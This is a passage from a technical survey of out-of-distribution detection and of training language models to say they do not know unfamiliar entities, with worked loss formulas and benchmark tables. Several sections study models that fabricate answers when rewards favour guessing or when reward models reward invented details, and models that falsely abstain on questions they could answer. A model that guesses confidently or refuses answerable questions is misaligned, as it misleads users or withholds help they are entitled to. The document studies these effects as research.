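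As a harder test, the follow-up trained probes with Polish questions and tested them on unseen names with English questions, and vice versa. Probes for Bielik kept 98% to 100% of their AUROC, but those for two Gemma 4 models kept only 74% to 93%.

What the probe learns also depends on which unknown names it is trained on. In Gemma 4 12B, a probe trained to separate famous from invented names gave obscure and popular real entities similar scores, with a rank correlation between score and popularity of only 0.09. Such a probe would accept many real names that the model knows almost nothing about. On the earlier set of names, a probe trained to separate famous from obscure real names in the same model reached an average AUROC of 0.94. The unknown group should therefore include both invented names and real names that the model cannot describe.

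## Training classifiers on examples of the unknown

Most of the scores described so far use a classifier that has had only ordinary training. Developers can also train the classifier on examples from outside its classes, so that it learns to assign them low confidence. This makes it much better at rejecting unseen classes that resemble those examples, but it may help little with other unseen classes, or even make the classifier worse at rejecting them. Some critics argue that even with this training, a classifier's scores measure something other than whether an input is new.

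### Outlier exposure

*Outlier exposure* trains a classifier on its usual labeled data and, at the same time, on a large collection of unrelated inputs, the outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took trained classifiers and briefly trained them further to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr],$$

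where $x$ is a known input with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier and $K$ is the number of classes. The term on the left is the usual training error, which is small when the right class gets a high probability. The term on the right is smallest when an outlier gets the same probability, $1/K$, for every class. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% costs 3.08, while one with a third for each class costs only 1.10. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers weigh. Hendrycks and his coauthors used 0.5 for images and 1 for text, values that hardly affected accuracy on the known classes. The finished system still rejects inputs with low softmax confidence, so it runs as fast as before.

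A fair test needs unknown inputs that differ from the training outliers. For classifiers of small photographs, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing any pictures that were also in the CIFAR datasets. For text classifiers, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. The unknown inputs in the test came from other sources, such as textures, scenes and random noise. In the table, "false alarms" are known inputs that the system rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95% of the unknown images or 90% of the unknown texts. This is the reverse of FPR@95, which counts unknown inputs that the system accepts.

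| Known classes | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals, vehicles) | 0.893 | 0.978 | 35% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (varied objects) | 0.731 | 0.879 | 63% | 39% |
| Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66% | 14% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 64% | 28% |
| Newsgroup topics | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42% | 5% |
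| Types of question | 0.821 | 0.993 | 44% | 1% |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 | 75% | 27% |

The method also helped generative models, which can assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles they trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one such model to give outliers a lower likelihood than known images, and its AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.16 to 0.76. They also trained a small language model to assign equal probability to every token on Wikipedia text. Its score for distinguishing its own training source from other text rose from 0.81 to 0.99. A chatbot would need to learn a readable refusal instead, because a model that gives every token equal probability writes gibberish.

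### Choosing the outliers

Random noise makes poor training outliers. The classifiers quickly memorized its statistical pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Artificial images generated to lie near the boundaries between classes raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, but adding real photographs raised it to 0.972.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when all its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier did better with outliers from 30 classes than from 10, but going beyond 50 classes brought almost no further improvement. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images worsened results very little.

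Outliers could improve detection without resembling the unknown inputs in the test. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis. Resemblance to the known inputs was more important. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly after the researchers processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the known text. Without that step, a network may learn a superficial clue that distinguishes the outliers, and then fail on unknown inputs that lack it. Invented names with odd spellings could give a language model the same kind of clue.

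### An extra class, or shorter hidden states

A more obvious design is to add a "none of these" class and train it on the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this worked less well than spreading the probability evenly. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) suggest that this is because an extra class requires the hidden states of all unknown inputs to lie in one region, even if some of them closely resemble a known class. For example, the hidden state for a fox would have to be near those for cactuses and trucks, and far from those for dogs.

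Their *Entropic Open-Set loss* avoids this requirement by using the same penalty as outlier exposure, which they published a month earlier. Their second loss, *Objectosphere*, also controls the length of the hidden state $z$. It adds

$$\lambda\max(\xi-\lVert z\rVert,0)^2\ \text{ for a known input},\qquad \lambda\lVert z\rVert^2\ \text{ for an unknown one}.$$

With $\xi=10$, a known image whose hidden state has a length of 7 receives a penalty of $9\lambda$, and one with a length of 12 receives none. An unknown image with a length of 3 also receives a penalty of $9\lambda$, which falls only if its hidden state gets shorter. If the final layer has no constant terms, a hidden state of zero gives every class a logit of zero, and so the same probability. Penalizing the length rules out long hidden states at right angles to the weights of every class. These can also produce equal probabilities,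 but a small disturbance may then produce a confident label.

Ordinary networks already produce shorter hidden states for unknown inputs, and Objectosphere increases the difference. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, using Latin letters as the unknown examples, and tested it on Devanagari characters. In an ordinary network, the average hidden state length was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari. With Objectosphere, the averages were 77 and 2.

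The table shows the share of known images that the system both accepted and labeled correctly when the threshold was set to accept 1% of unknown images. The photograph classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, with images from half of the broad groups in CIFAR-100 as the unknown examples.

| Training | Digits vs. Devanagari | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs. rest of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
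| Ordinary | 8% | 46% | 23% |
| Extra class | 75% | 48% | 34% |
| Entropic Open-Set | 96% | 43% | 35% |
| Objectosphere | 97% | 51% | 36% |
| Objectosphere, confidence multiplied by length | no gain | 55% | 43% |

On digits, both new losses were far better than the extra class. On photographs, the Entropic loss was no better than the extra class overall, and most of the improvement came from using the length as part of the score. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) used Objectosphere to identify amino acids from the light they scatter, and got 89% fewer inconclusive results than with the Entropic loss. Objectosphere's drawback is that someone has to choose both $\lambda$ and $\xi$.

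The extra class did better in later comparisons. On CIFAR-100, *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported an average AUROC of 0.902 for outlier exposure and 0.885 to 0.902 for an extra class, depending on how the score used the extra class's output. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a network to recognize healthy leaves and four diseases in photographs of apple trees, with 1,600 pictures of miscellaneous objects as outliers. The extra class separated the leaves from cars, textures and flowers with an AUROC of at least 0.999, while outlier exposure reached 0.87, 0.93 and 0.83, respectively.

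The comparison is not quite even, because Shah trained the network with the extra class starting from a general-purpose network, whereas outlier exposure only adjusted a finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate. The task also suits an extra class, because apple leaves look much alike and almost everything else looks different from them.

### Good results on small benchmarks, worse ones on large

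*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found that methods that do well in one field tend to do well in the other. Outlier exposure performed best on the standard benchmarks of both fields, but it did worse than ordinary training on larger benchmarks. The table gives average AUROC, with the largest logit as the score.

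| Test | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs. six other datasets | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Four small open-set benchmarks | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| Large scale, unseen classes | 0.841 | 0.808 (scenes as outliers), 0.711 (web photographs) |
| Large scale, altered images of known classes | 0.773 | 0.712 (scenes), 0.731 (web photographs) |

Outlier exposure lowered AUROC from 0.813 to 0.802 on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the small benchmarks. In the large-scale tests, using scenes as outliers helped slightly with unseen ImageNet classes but lowered AUROC from 0.883 to 0.792 on the easier half of the unseen bird species.

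Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the outliers are to the unknown test inputs. The nearest neighbors of the unknown images were usually training outliers in the small benchmarks but often were not at large scale, and AUROC fell as the distance between the unknown images and the outliers grew. Even on the small benchmarks, replacing the usual 300,000 random images with 15 million web photographs gave worse results.

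The earlier success with emojis came on easier tests. House numbers look unlike almost everything else, so a network can learn what is not a house number from nearly any outliers. It can learn little from photographs of scenes about how a new bird species differs from the ones it knows. Dhamija and colleagues had also found that using letters as outliers in training protected their digit classifier against photographs, but using photographs did not protect it against letters.

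Some recent methods change the target that the network learns to predict for outliers. According to *AOE* (2026), training the network to give every known class equal probability draws the known and unknown classes closer together. Equal probabilities also ignore real similarities, such as a fox being more like a dog than an airplane. The method instead softens the network's own predictions for each outlier and uses them as the target. This helps little when the outliers resemble none of the known classes, because the softened predictions are then almost equal anyway.

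*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states instead of the probabilities. The network learns one small set of directions that describes known inputs well and another that describes outliers well. A new input's score is the error of the outlier description minus the error of the known one. Suppose, ignoring some preprocessing, that the known direction is (1, 0), the outlier direction is (0, 1) and the input is (0.8, 0.6). The known direction leaves out the 0.6, a squared error of 0.36, and the outlier direction leaves out the 0.8, a squared error of 0.64. The score is 0.28, so the input looks more like a known one. The outlier directions still come from the training outliers, which may not represent the inputs the system receives later.

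### The case that classifier scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better outlier examples or scores cannot fix the underlying problem. Ordinary training teaches a classifier which known label fits an input best, but does not require it to represent whether the input belongs to any known class.

A classifier can be very uncertain between labels even when an image contains nothing new. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, which are all ImageNet classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain which label to choose. Li's group used human annotations to find ImageNet pictures that fit several labels. Networks were much less certain about these pictures than about other known images, and their scores separated the pictures from unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found similar confusion in classifiers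 trained on partly wrong labels, whose low-confidence errors on known classes got scores like those of unseen classes.

Conversely, a network can assign high confidence to a new kind of input. In one comparison, 14 networks trained to classify the 1,000 ImageNet classes were tested on three collections of unknown images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of the unknown ones (the FPR@95), and three other scores based on the logits each accepted more than 60%. On pictures of striped textures, these scores all did about as well as chance.

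Li and colleagues report even higher rates for a text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions. But these pairs come from a different source than the training data and have the same three possible labels, so they are not a new class, and accepting them is correct for open-set recognition.

Distance between hidden states has two weaknesses. The more basic one is that the hidden states of known and unknown inputs may overlap. To measure the overlap, the researchers trained a linear classifier on hidden states from both groups and tested it on new images from the same groups. They call it an oracle because a real detector would not have the unknown images to learn from. Even with the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 on the hardest dataset. A nonlinear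 classifier or an earlier layer might separate some of the remaining images, so the researchers overstate the result when they call this error irreducible for any method that uses the features.

The other weakness of a distance is that it includes features unrelated to novelty. When the researchers used the unknown images to choose which features to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best features for one collection of unknown images made detection worse on the other two, so a developer cannot choose the right features without knowing what unknown inputs will arrive.

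### Why the usual remedies fall short

Outlier exposure leaves a network with only the known classes to choose from, so it can express novelty only as uncertainty between labels. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most collections of unseen classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure also lost more than 10% in accuracy on known classes when the images were distorted or came from another source. A network trained to give low confidence to anything unusual may also give low confidence to a dog in a raincoat. Accuracy on ordinary test images falls less. It dropped from 95.5% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10 in tests by Wang and colleagues, and did not drop in Shah's tests.

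An extra class lets a network classify an input as "none of these", but the training examples have to cover the kinds of unknown inputs it will later encounter. Li's group trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Developers of self-driving cars know that strange objects will appear on the road, but it is difficult to cover them in training because each one is strange in a different way.

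Another popular remedy is to measure the uncertainty in a network's weights, for example by training several copies and checking where their predictions differ. This uncertainty shrinks as the known training data grow. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, it would disappear and could no longer flag a photograph of an airplane as unknown. In a small demonstration with three classes, more training data made detection of unknown inputs worse.

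Generative models might seem to avoid the whole problem. But the chance that an input is unknown depends on a ratio,

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{unknown})}{p(x\mid\text{known})},$$

and such a model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with known values that follow a bell curve around 0 and unknown ones that follow a bell curve around 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the known values finds −2 just as suspicious as 2, although −2 is almost certainly known. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, finds larger values more suspicious throughout and reaches 0.92.

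### Replies to the argument

A score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it usually agrees with the right one. In the benchmark results it often does, and the agreement can improve. On the hardest of the three image collections, FPR@95 for the largest logit fell from 85% with the smallest network in the comparison to 45% with the largest network.

Broad pretraining seems to account for much of this progress, and Li and colleagues accept that it helps. A network trained on many kinds of things learns features that its final task does not need, and some of those features distinguish new classes. Across 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting new classes. Some of the best results are inflated, though, because those networks were pretrained on the "unseen" classes.

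Imperfect rejection can still be useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs come from unseen classes. With an FPR@95 of 66.5%, the system correctly rejects about 34 of them and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 known inputs. This is worthwhile if a false label does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is easily true in a medical setting. The false rejections also do less harm than this comparison assumes, because the classifier would have mislabeled some of those known inputs anyway. With an FPR@95 of 20%, the system would reject 80 unseen inputs for the same 45 false rejections.

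The most striking failures in the argument come from classifiers trained on very few classes. In one network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, the distance between hidden states barely distinguished dogs from these classes (AUROC 0.54). Another, trained only on cars and trucks, labeled dogs as trucks with high confidence. The extra class failed on hamsters in a network with two known classes, and the demonstration that more data can hurt used three. Training on so few classes does little to teach a network what a dog looks like. Dietterich and Guyer found that additional training classes improve detection, which suggests that these failures would be milder in a network trained on more classes. The loss of accuracy under outlier exposure was measured in a network with ten classes, so its size in networks with more classes is uncertain. The results on images with several labels, the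 high FPR@95 and the oracle tests come from networks trained on 1,000 classes, so they do not depend on a small number of classes.

Language models learn about far more things than any of these classifiers, and a probe on their hidden states is the same kind of test as the oracle. The probes in the Bielik study separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, so the hidden states for these two groups barely overlap. But probes still need representative training examples. A probe trained only on famous and invented names can fail on obscure real ones, just as the network trained on cups and skyscrapers failed on hamsters.

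## Training language models to say they do not know an entity

A language model can be trained on questions it cannot answer, with a sentence such as "I don't know" as the target. This is the counterpart of outlier exposure, and it can greatly reduce invented answers about unknown entities. But it often makes a model decline questions it used to answer correctly, and the new behavior does not always carry over to other kinds of questions.

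### Turning a model's mistakes into training examples

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question in a training set several times and grade the answers.
2. If the model is right often enough, keep a correct answer as the target.
3. Otherwise, replace the target with an admission of ignorance.
4. Mix the two groups and *fine-tune* the model on them, which means continuing its training on this smaller set of examples.

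Suppose we ask the model ten times what kind of work a person does. For Frédéric Chopin it answers "composer" every time, so the training target stays "composer". For Roman Lewandowicz, the invented footballer, no answer can be right, so the target becomes "I don't know".

Obscure real people are harder to label as known or unknown. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Scott McGrew, a journalist. The model's most probable answers were wrong, such as "film director", but it sometimes produced "journalist" when its tokens were sampled at random. If two of ten answers are right, whether McGrew counts as known depends on the labeling method.

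In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model each question only once. They keep the true answer in every training target and add "I am sure" if the model got the question right or "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. The trained model still gives an answer before saying whether it is sure, so an application has to hide the answers marked unsure. In a variant, they sample ten answers to each question and mark as unsure the half of the questions whose answers vary most. A question about an unknown name would then be marked as sure if the model made the same guess every time.

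Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sample ten answers to each question and, when the model does not know the answer, replace the whole training target with a statement that it does not know. In their simplest version, a question counts as known if at least one of the ten answers is correct. Another version adds a statement of confidence to the known answers, such as "I'm about 90% confident". A third uses all ten samples as separate training examples and replaces only the wrong ones.

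*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related method that Meta used for its own models. Llama 3 generates a question about a snippet of its pre-training text, answers it several times, and grades the answers against the snippet. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 generates a refusal, which becomes the training target. Because the questions come from text the model has seen, they train it to decline questions about facts it failed to retain, but include no entities it never encountered.

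The table shows the targets for the three people, assuming that the single answer in R-Tuning is wrong for McGrew.

| Method | Chopin (10 of 10 right) | McGrew (2 of 10) | Lewandowicz (0 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | "Composer", sure | "Journalist", unsure | No true answer to use |
| Alignment for Honesty, one in ten is enough | "Composer" | "Journalist" | "I don't know" |
| Alignment for Honesty, all samples | "Composer" ten times | "Journalist" twice, "I don't know" eight times | "I don't know" ten times |
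| Llama 3 | No refusal | Probably no refusal | Would not come up |

### Why the target must depend on what the model knows

A model will never see most unknown names during fine-tuning, so training on some of them has to affect its answers about others. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how this can happen. When a training question is unfamiliar, nothing the model has learned points to the right answer. It can still reduce its training error by making a "blind guess" that ignores the question and fits the targets of all unfamiliar examples as well as possible:

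$$P_{\text{blind}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}-\log P(y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the target for question $i$. The solution is simply how often each target occurs. If the training data give the birthplaces of 100 unfamiliar people, and 30 of them are London, the blind guess gives London a probability of 30%. If all 100 targets are "I don't know", it gives that reply 100%. Kang and colleagues propose that the model falls back on this guess whenever it meets an unfamiliar question later.

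They tested this on multiple-choice questions by making the targets of unfamiliar training examples half B and half C, while familiar examples used all four letters. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of a set of trivia questions:

- With true answers as all the targets, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
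- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets assigned at random, its replies did not vary with familiarity in this way.

The random version shows why a developer has to add refusals only to questions that the model being trained cannot answer. Outlier exposure does not need examples chosen for a particular model. A photograph of a fox is an outlier for every classifier of cats and dogs, whereas a question about McGrew is an outlier only for models that do not know him.

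Training a model to refuse is closer to adding an extra class for unknown inputs than to training it to give equal probabilities, as outlier exposure does. Dhamija and colleagues objected that an extra class forces very different inputs into one region. This may matter less for unknown entities, because their hidden states are already similar. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the end of prompts in a late layer of Llama 3 8B. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was about 0.5 when the model made up an answer that depended little on the name and about 0.2 when it recalled a correct fact.

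### What happens when a model learns new facts instead

A developer might prefer to teach the model the missing facts. Gekhman and colleagues tested the side effects of this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of example questions, and each time they collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. A fact counted as unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

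The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Early in training, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, they reduced its accuracy on other questions only slightly. As it learned more of them, that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number learned. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0% and was 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

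The damage also extended to types of questions that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unknown places are can make a model worse at saying who founded a company. This fits the idea that the model learns to give answers that its own knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another effect, in which learning a new fact makes the name in the answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

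Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers the model did not know with "I don't know". After this change, the model answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 training passes, so the replacement seemed to prevent most of the damage from long training.

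R-Tuning does not fully avoid the problem, because its targets include true answers that the model does not know. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, and the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment appeared later in training, so training longer on these targets could be riskier.

The choice of known examples also affects accuracy. A model fine-tuned only on facts it always recalled scored 60% on facts it recalled less consistently. Fine-tuning on the less consistent facts raised this to 70% and barely lowered the score on the facts it always recalled. Long training on facts like McGrew's job, which the model produced only when it picked tokens at random, did harm, though less than training on unknown facts. Counting a question as known after one correct answer in ten may therefore be too lenient.

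### How many correct answers a model loses

Yang and colleagues measured the benefit and the drawback of their training on Llama 2 Chat 13B, using 8,000 trivia questions. In the table, "unknown declined" is the share of questions declined among those the model did not answer correctly before or after training. False abstention is the share of previously correct answers that turned into refusals. The easy questions are ones the model was very likely to know. The papers appeared in 2023.

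| Method | Trivia: unknown declined | Trivia: false abstention | New papers: unknown declined | Easy questions: false abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 34% | 13% | 29% | 2% |
| One correct answer in ten is enough | 48% | 10% | 34% | 8% |
| The same, with confidence in words | 59% | 11% | 80% | 4% |
| All ten samples | 68% | 16% | 86% | 9% |

Training that included information about the model's confidence worked much better on the new papers, although all the training questions were trivia. But the papers and the easy questions differ in subject as well as in familiarity, so a model that declined every question about scientific papers would also do well on both tests.

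The losses can be much larger. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that changing the target to "I don't know" for every question the model failed lowered accuracy from 45% to 29% on one set of trivia questions and from 25% to 16% on another. They identify two causes. First, questions with very similar hidden states can get opposite targets, depending on whether the model answered them correctly. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model can recall. When they fine-tuned a model only on questions it already answered well, it improved on 69% of the multiple-choice questions it had been doing poorly on. An "I don't know" target chosen before training would be out of date for some of these.

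Their remedy, CRaFT, starts with such a trial run and discards the failed questions on which the model improves. Of the remaining failures, it assigns "I don't know" as the target answer to those the model answers least consistently. This improved overall performance in their tests, but it could leave out some of the most important examples. If a model calls Lewandowicz a footballer ten times out of ten, CRaFT would tend not to train it to decline, because its answers are so consistent. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) has the same aim of limiting both false abstention and fabrication, but chooses its training examples according to the model's internal beliefs.

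Cheang and colleagues found that the kind of error in the training data matters. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the predicted answer changed. If the answer changed a lot, the model had been relying on associations with the name. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for instance, because the two names often appear together. If the answer changed little, it had little to do with the person, as when the model said that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

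They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly and 1,000 it had got wrong through one kind of error, with refusals as the target answers for the second group. The table shows how often the model declined new questions.

| Errors used in training | Errors unrelated to the name | Errors from associations with the name | Previously correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the name | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
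| From associations with the name | 23.5% | 33% | not stated |

After training on errors unrelated to the name, the model declined most new questions that it would have answered with this kind of error. But it declined questions it would have answered correctly about as often as questions where associations would have led it to a wrong answer, so it had not learned to tell these two apart. Errors from associations were more common for popular people and places, while most errors about obscure ones were unrelated to the name. Fine-tuning on refusals can therefore teach a model to decline questions about unfamiliar entities, but it does much less to prevent false claims about entities the model recognizes.

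### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, a grader gives each a numerical reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. This doesn't require choosing a target reply for each question in advance, so if the model learns to answer a question during training, the rewards it receives change accordingly.

Kang and colleagues trained a model with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned −3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a guess could score higher but not lower. When abstaining earned 0, the model increasingly abstained on them. Abstaining then scored better than guessing at random among four options, which earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average.

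Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training compares each reply's reward $r_i$ with those of other replies to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Suppose the model gives four replies about McGrew: one correct, two wrong and one abstention. The mean reward is −0.25, so the abstention has an advantage of about +0.30. With two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the mean is +0.25 and the abstention's advantage is about −0.30. Training therefore favors abstention when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If abstaining earned −1 like a wrong answer, it would never have an advantage over guessing.

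Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and tested it on that set and three others. They compared TruthRL with ordinary fine-tuning, a method based on R-Tuning, and a method from *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) that uses reinforcement learning to teach refusals. Their version of R-Tuning replaces the true answer in the training data with "I don't know" if 256 sampled answers are all wrong. The table gives averages for questions asked without supporting documents.

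| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| True answers only | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| R-Tuning with replaced targets | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| Method from *Rejection Improves Reliability* | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns −1 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 31% | 21% | 49% |

The R-Tuning and TruthRL models abstained about equally often, but the TruthRL model gave 50% more correct answers. It was much better at choosing which questions to decline, and its share of correct answers was only about one percentage point lower than the original model's. The result was less favorable for Qwen 2.5 7B, where TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 61% to 13% but also reduced correct answers from 23% to 19%.

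The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and abstaining earns $r$, answering pays off when

$$p-(1-p)>r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining thus correspond to minimum confidences of 25%, 50% and 75% for answering. In a test where the model also received documents, it abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions, respectively. Wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%, and correct answers fell from 58% to 57% and then 51%.

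Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the model with +1 for abstaining on questions it had failed before training. This slightly worsened the balance between correct and wrong answers. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model's knowledge changed, which is one of the causes of false abstention that Zhu and colleagues identified.

Long answers such as biographies are harder to grade because they can contain dozens of claims. Developers often use a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how good a reply is, but this network can also lack knowledge of the person described. Kang and colleagues showed that a reward model then makes a default guess, which depends on the unfamiliar examples in its training data. If all those examples were correct, it predicts that unfamiliar claims are correct and so rewards invented details. They trained more conservative reward models,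 which avoid giving unfamiliar claims high scores. Language models trained with these reward models wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

A more recent method, *Abstain-R1* (2026), also rewards the model for explaining what information is missing. In most subjects, it made a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters refuse unanswerable questions more often. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed similar or improved slightly in most subjects.

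*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models can search documents, gives less encouraging results for several trained models. Two of them had learned to answer only from the documents. Training raised their correct abstentions from 36% and 57% to about 90%, but they attempted only about 43% of answerable questions. The study concludes that training moved models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it. The models were trained in settings different from the benchmark's, so the two that rely on documents may have declined questions they could have answered from memory.

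### How reasoning training removes refusals

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A reward that scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer encourages guessing, as in the version of TruthRL that gives both −1. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary training of this kind could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%. They made 10% of the training problems unanswerable by leaving out necessary information or making it ambiguous. This restored much of the lost refusal behavior with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

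*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which the reasoning models had been trained on. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Most of these categories do not involve unknown entities, so the size of the effect could differ for invented names.

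Models may still be able to recognize unanswerable questions after this training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often do not indicate this in their output. If the same is true of unfamiliar names, restoring refusals would mainly require training the model to use that internal signal. Shi and colleagues' success with a small share of unanswerable problems is consistent with this, but they did not test it on entities.

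### What carries over to other questions

R-Tuning seems to transfer very well to invented entities. The trained models declined 96% to 99% of UnknownBench's questions about made-up animals, foods and countries, compared with 2% to 7% before training. However, this test contained only questions that a model should decline, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Wei and colleagues tested their version of R-Tuning on school mathematics problems, which it had not been trained on. The model declined 91% of them and solved 2%, down from 83% before the training. The TruthRL model declined 3% and solved 85%. In this comparison, replacing targets taught a model to decline an unfamiliar type of task, while reinforcement learning did not.

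Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training models on half the topics in a set of factual questions and testing them on the other half. They measured average precision, which is high when models are more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Average precision was 93% to 94% on the training topics but only 69% to 77% on new ones. The drop may be because the new topics were harder, since average precision also depends on how many answers are correct. On the new topics, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in two of the three models.

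Other results on transfer are mixed. *Abstain-R1* reports better abstention on rare facts, including questions about South Indian classical music, a subject outside its training. But *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trained models on questions about facts at particular times, found that abstention was hard to transfer to other subjects.

These studies do not isolate the effect of entity type. Features for unknown names can respond to players, films, cities and songs, which suggests that training on one type could help with another. But the Bielik probes trained on cities transferred less well to people, so a training set should include several entity types.

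A model trained to refuse can stop doing so when its instructions change. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model handled none of the unanswerable questions correctly. The researchers recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the text that an application gives a model before the user's question. Developers also need to test without it, because other applications may leave it out.

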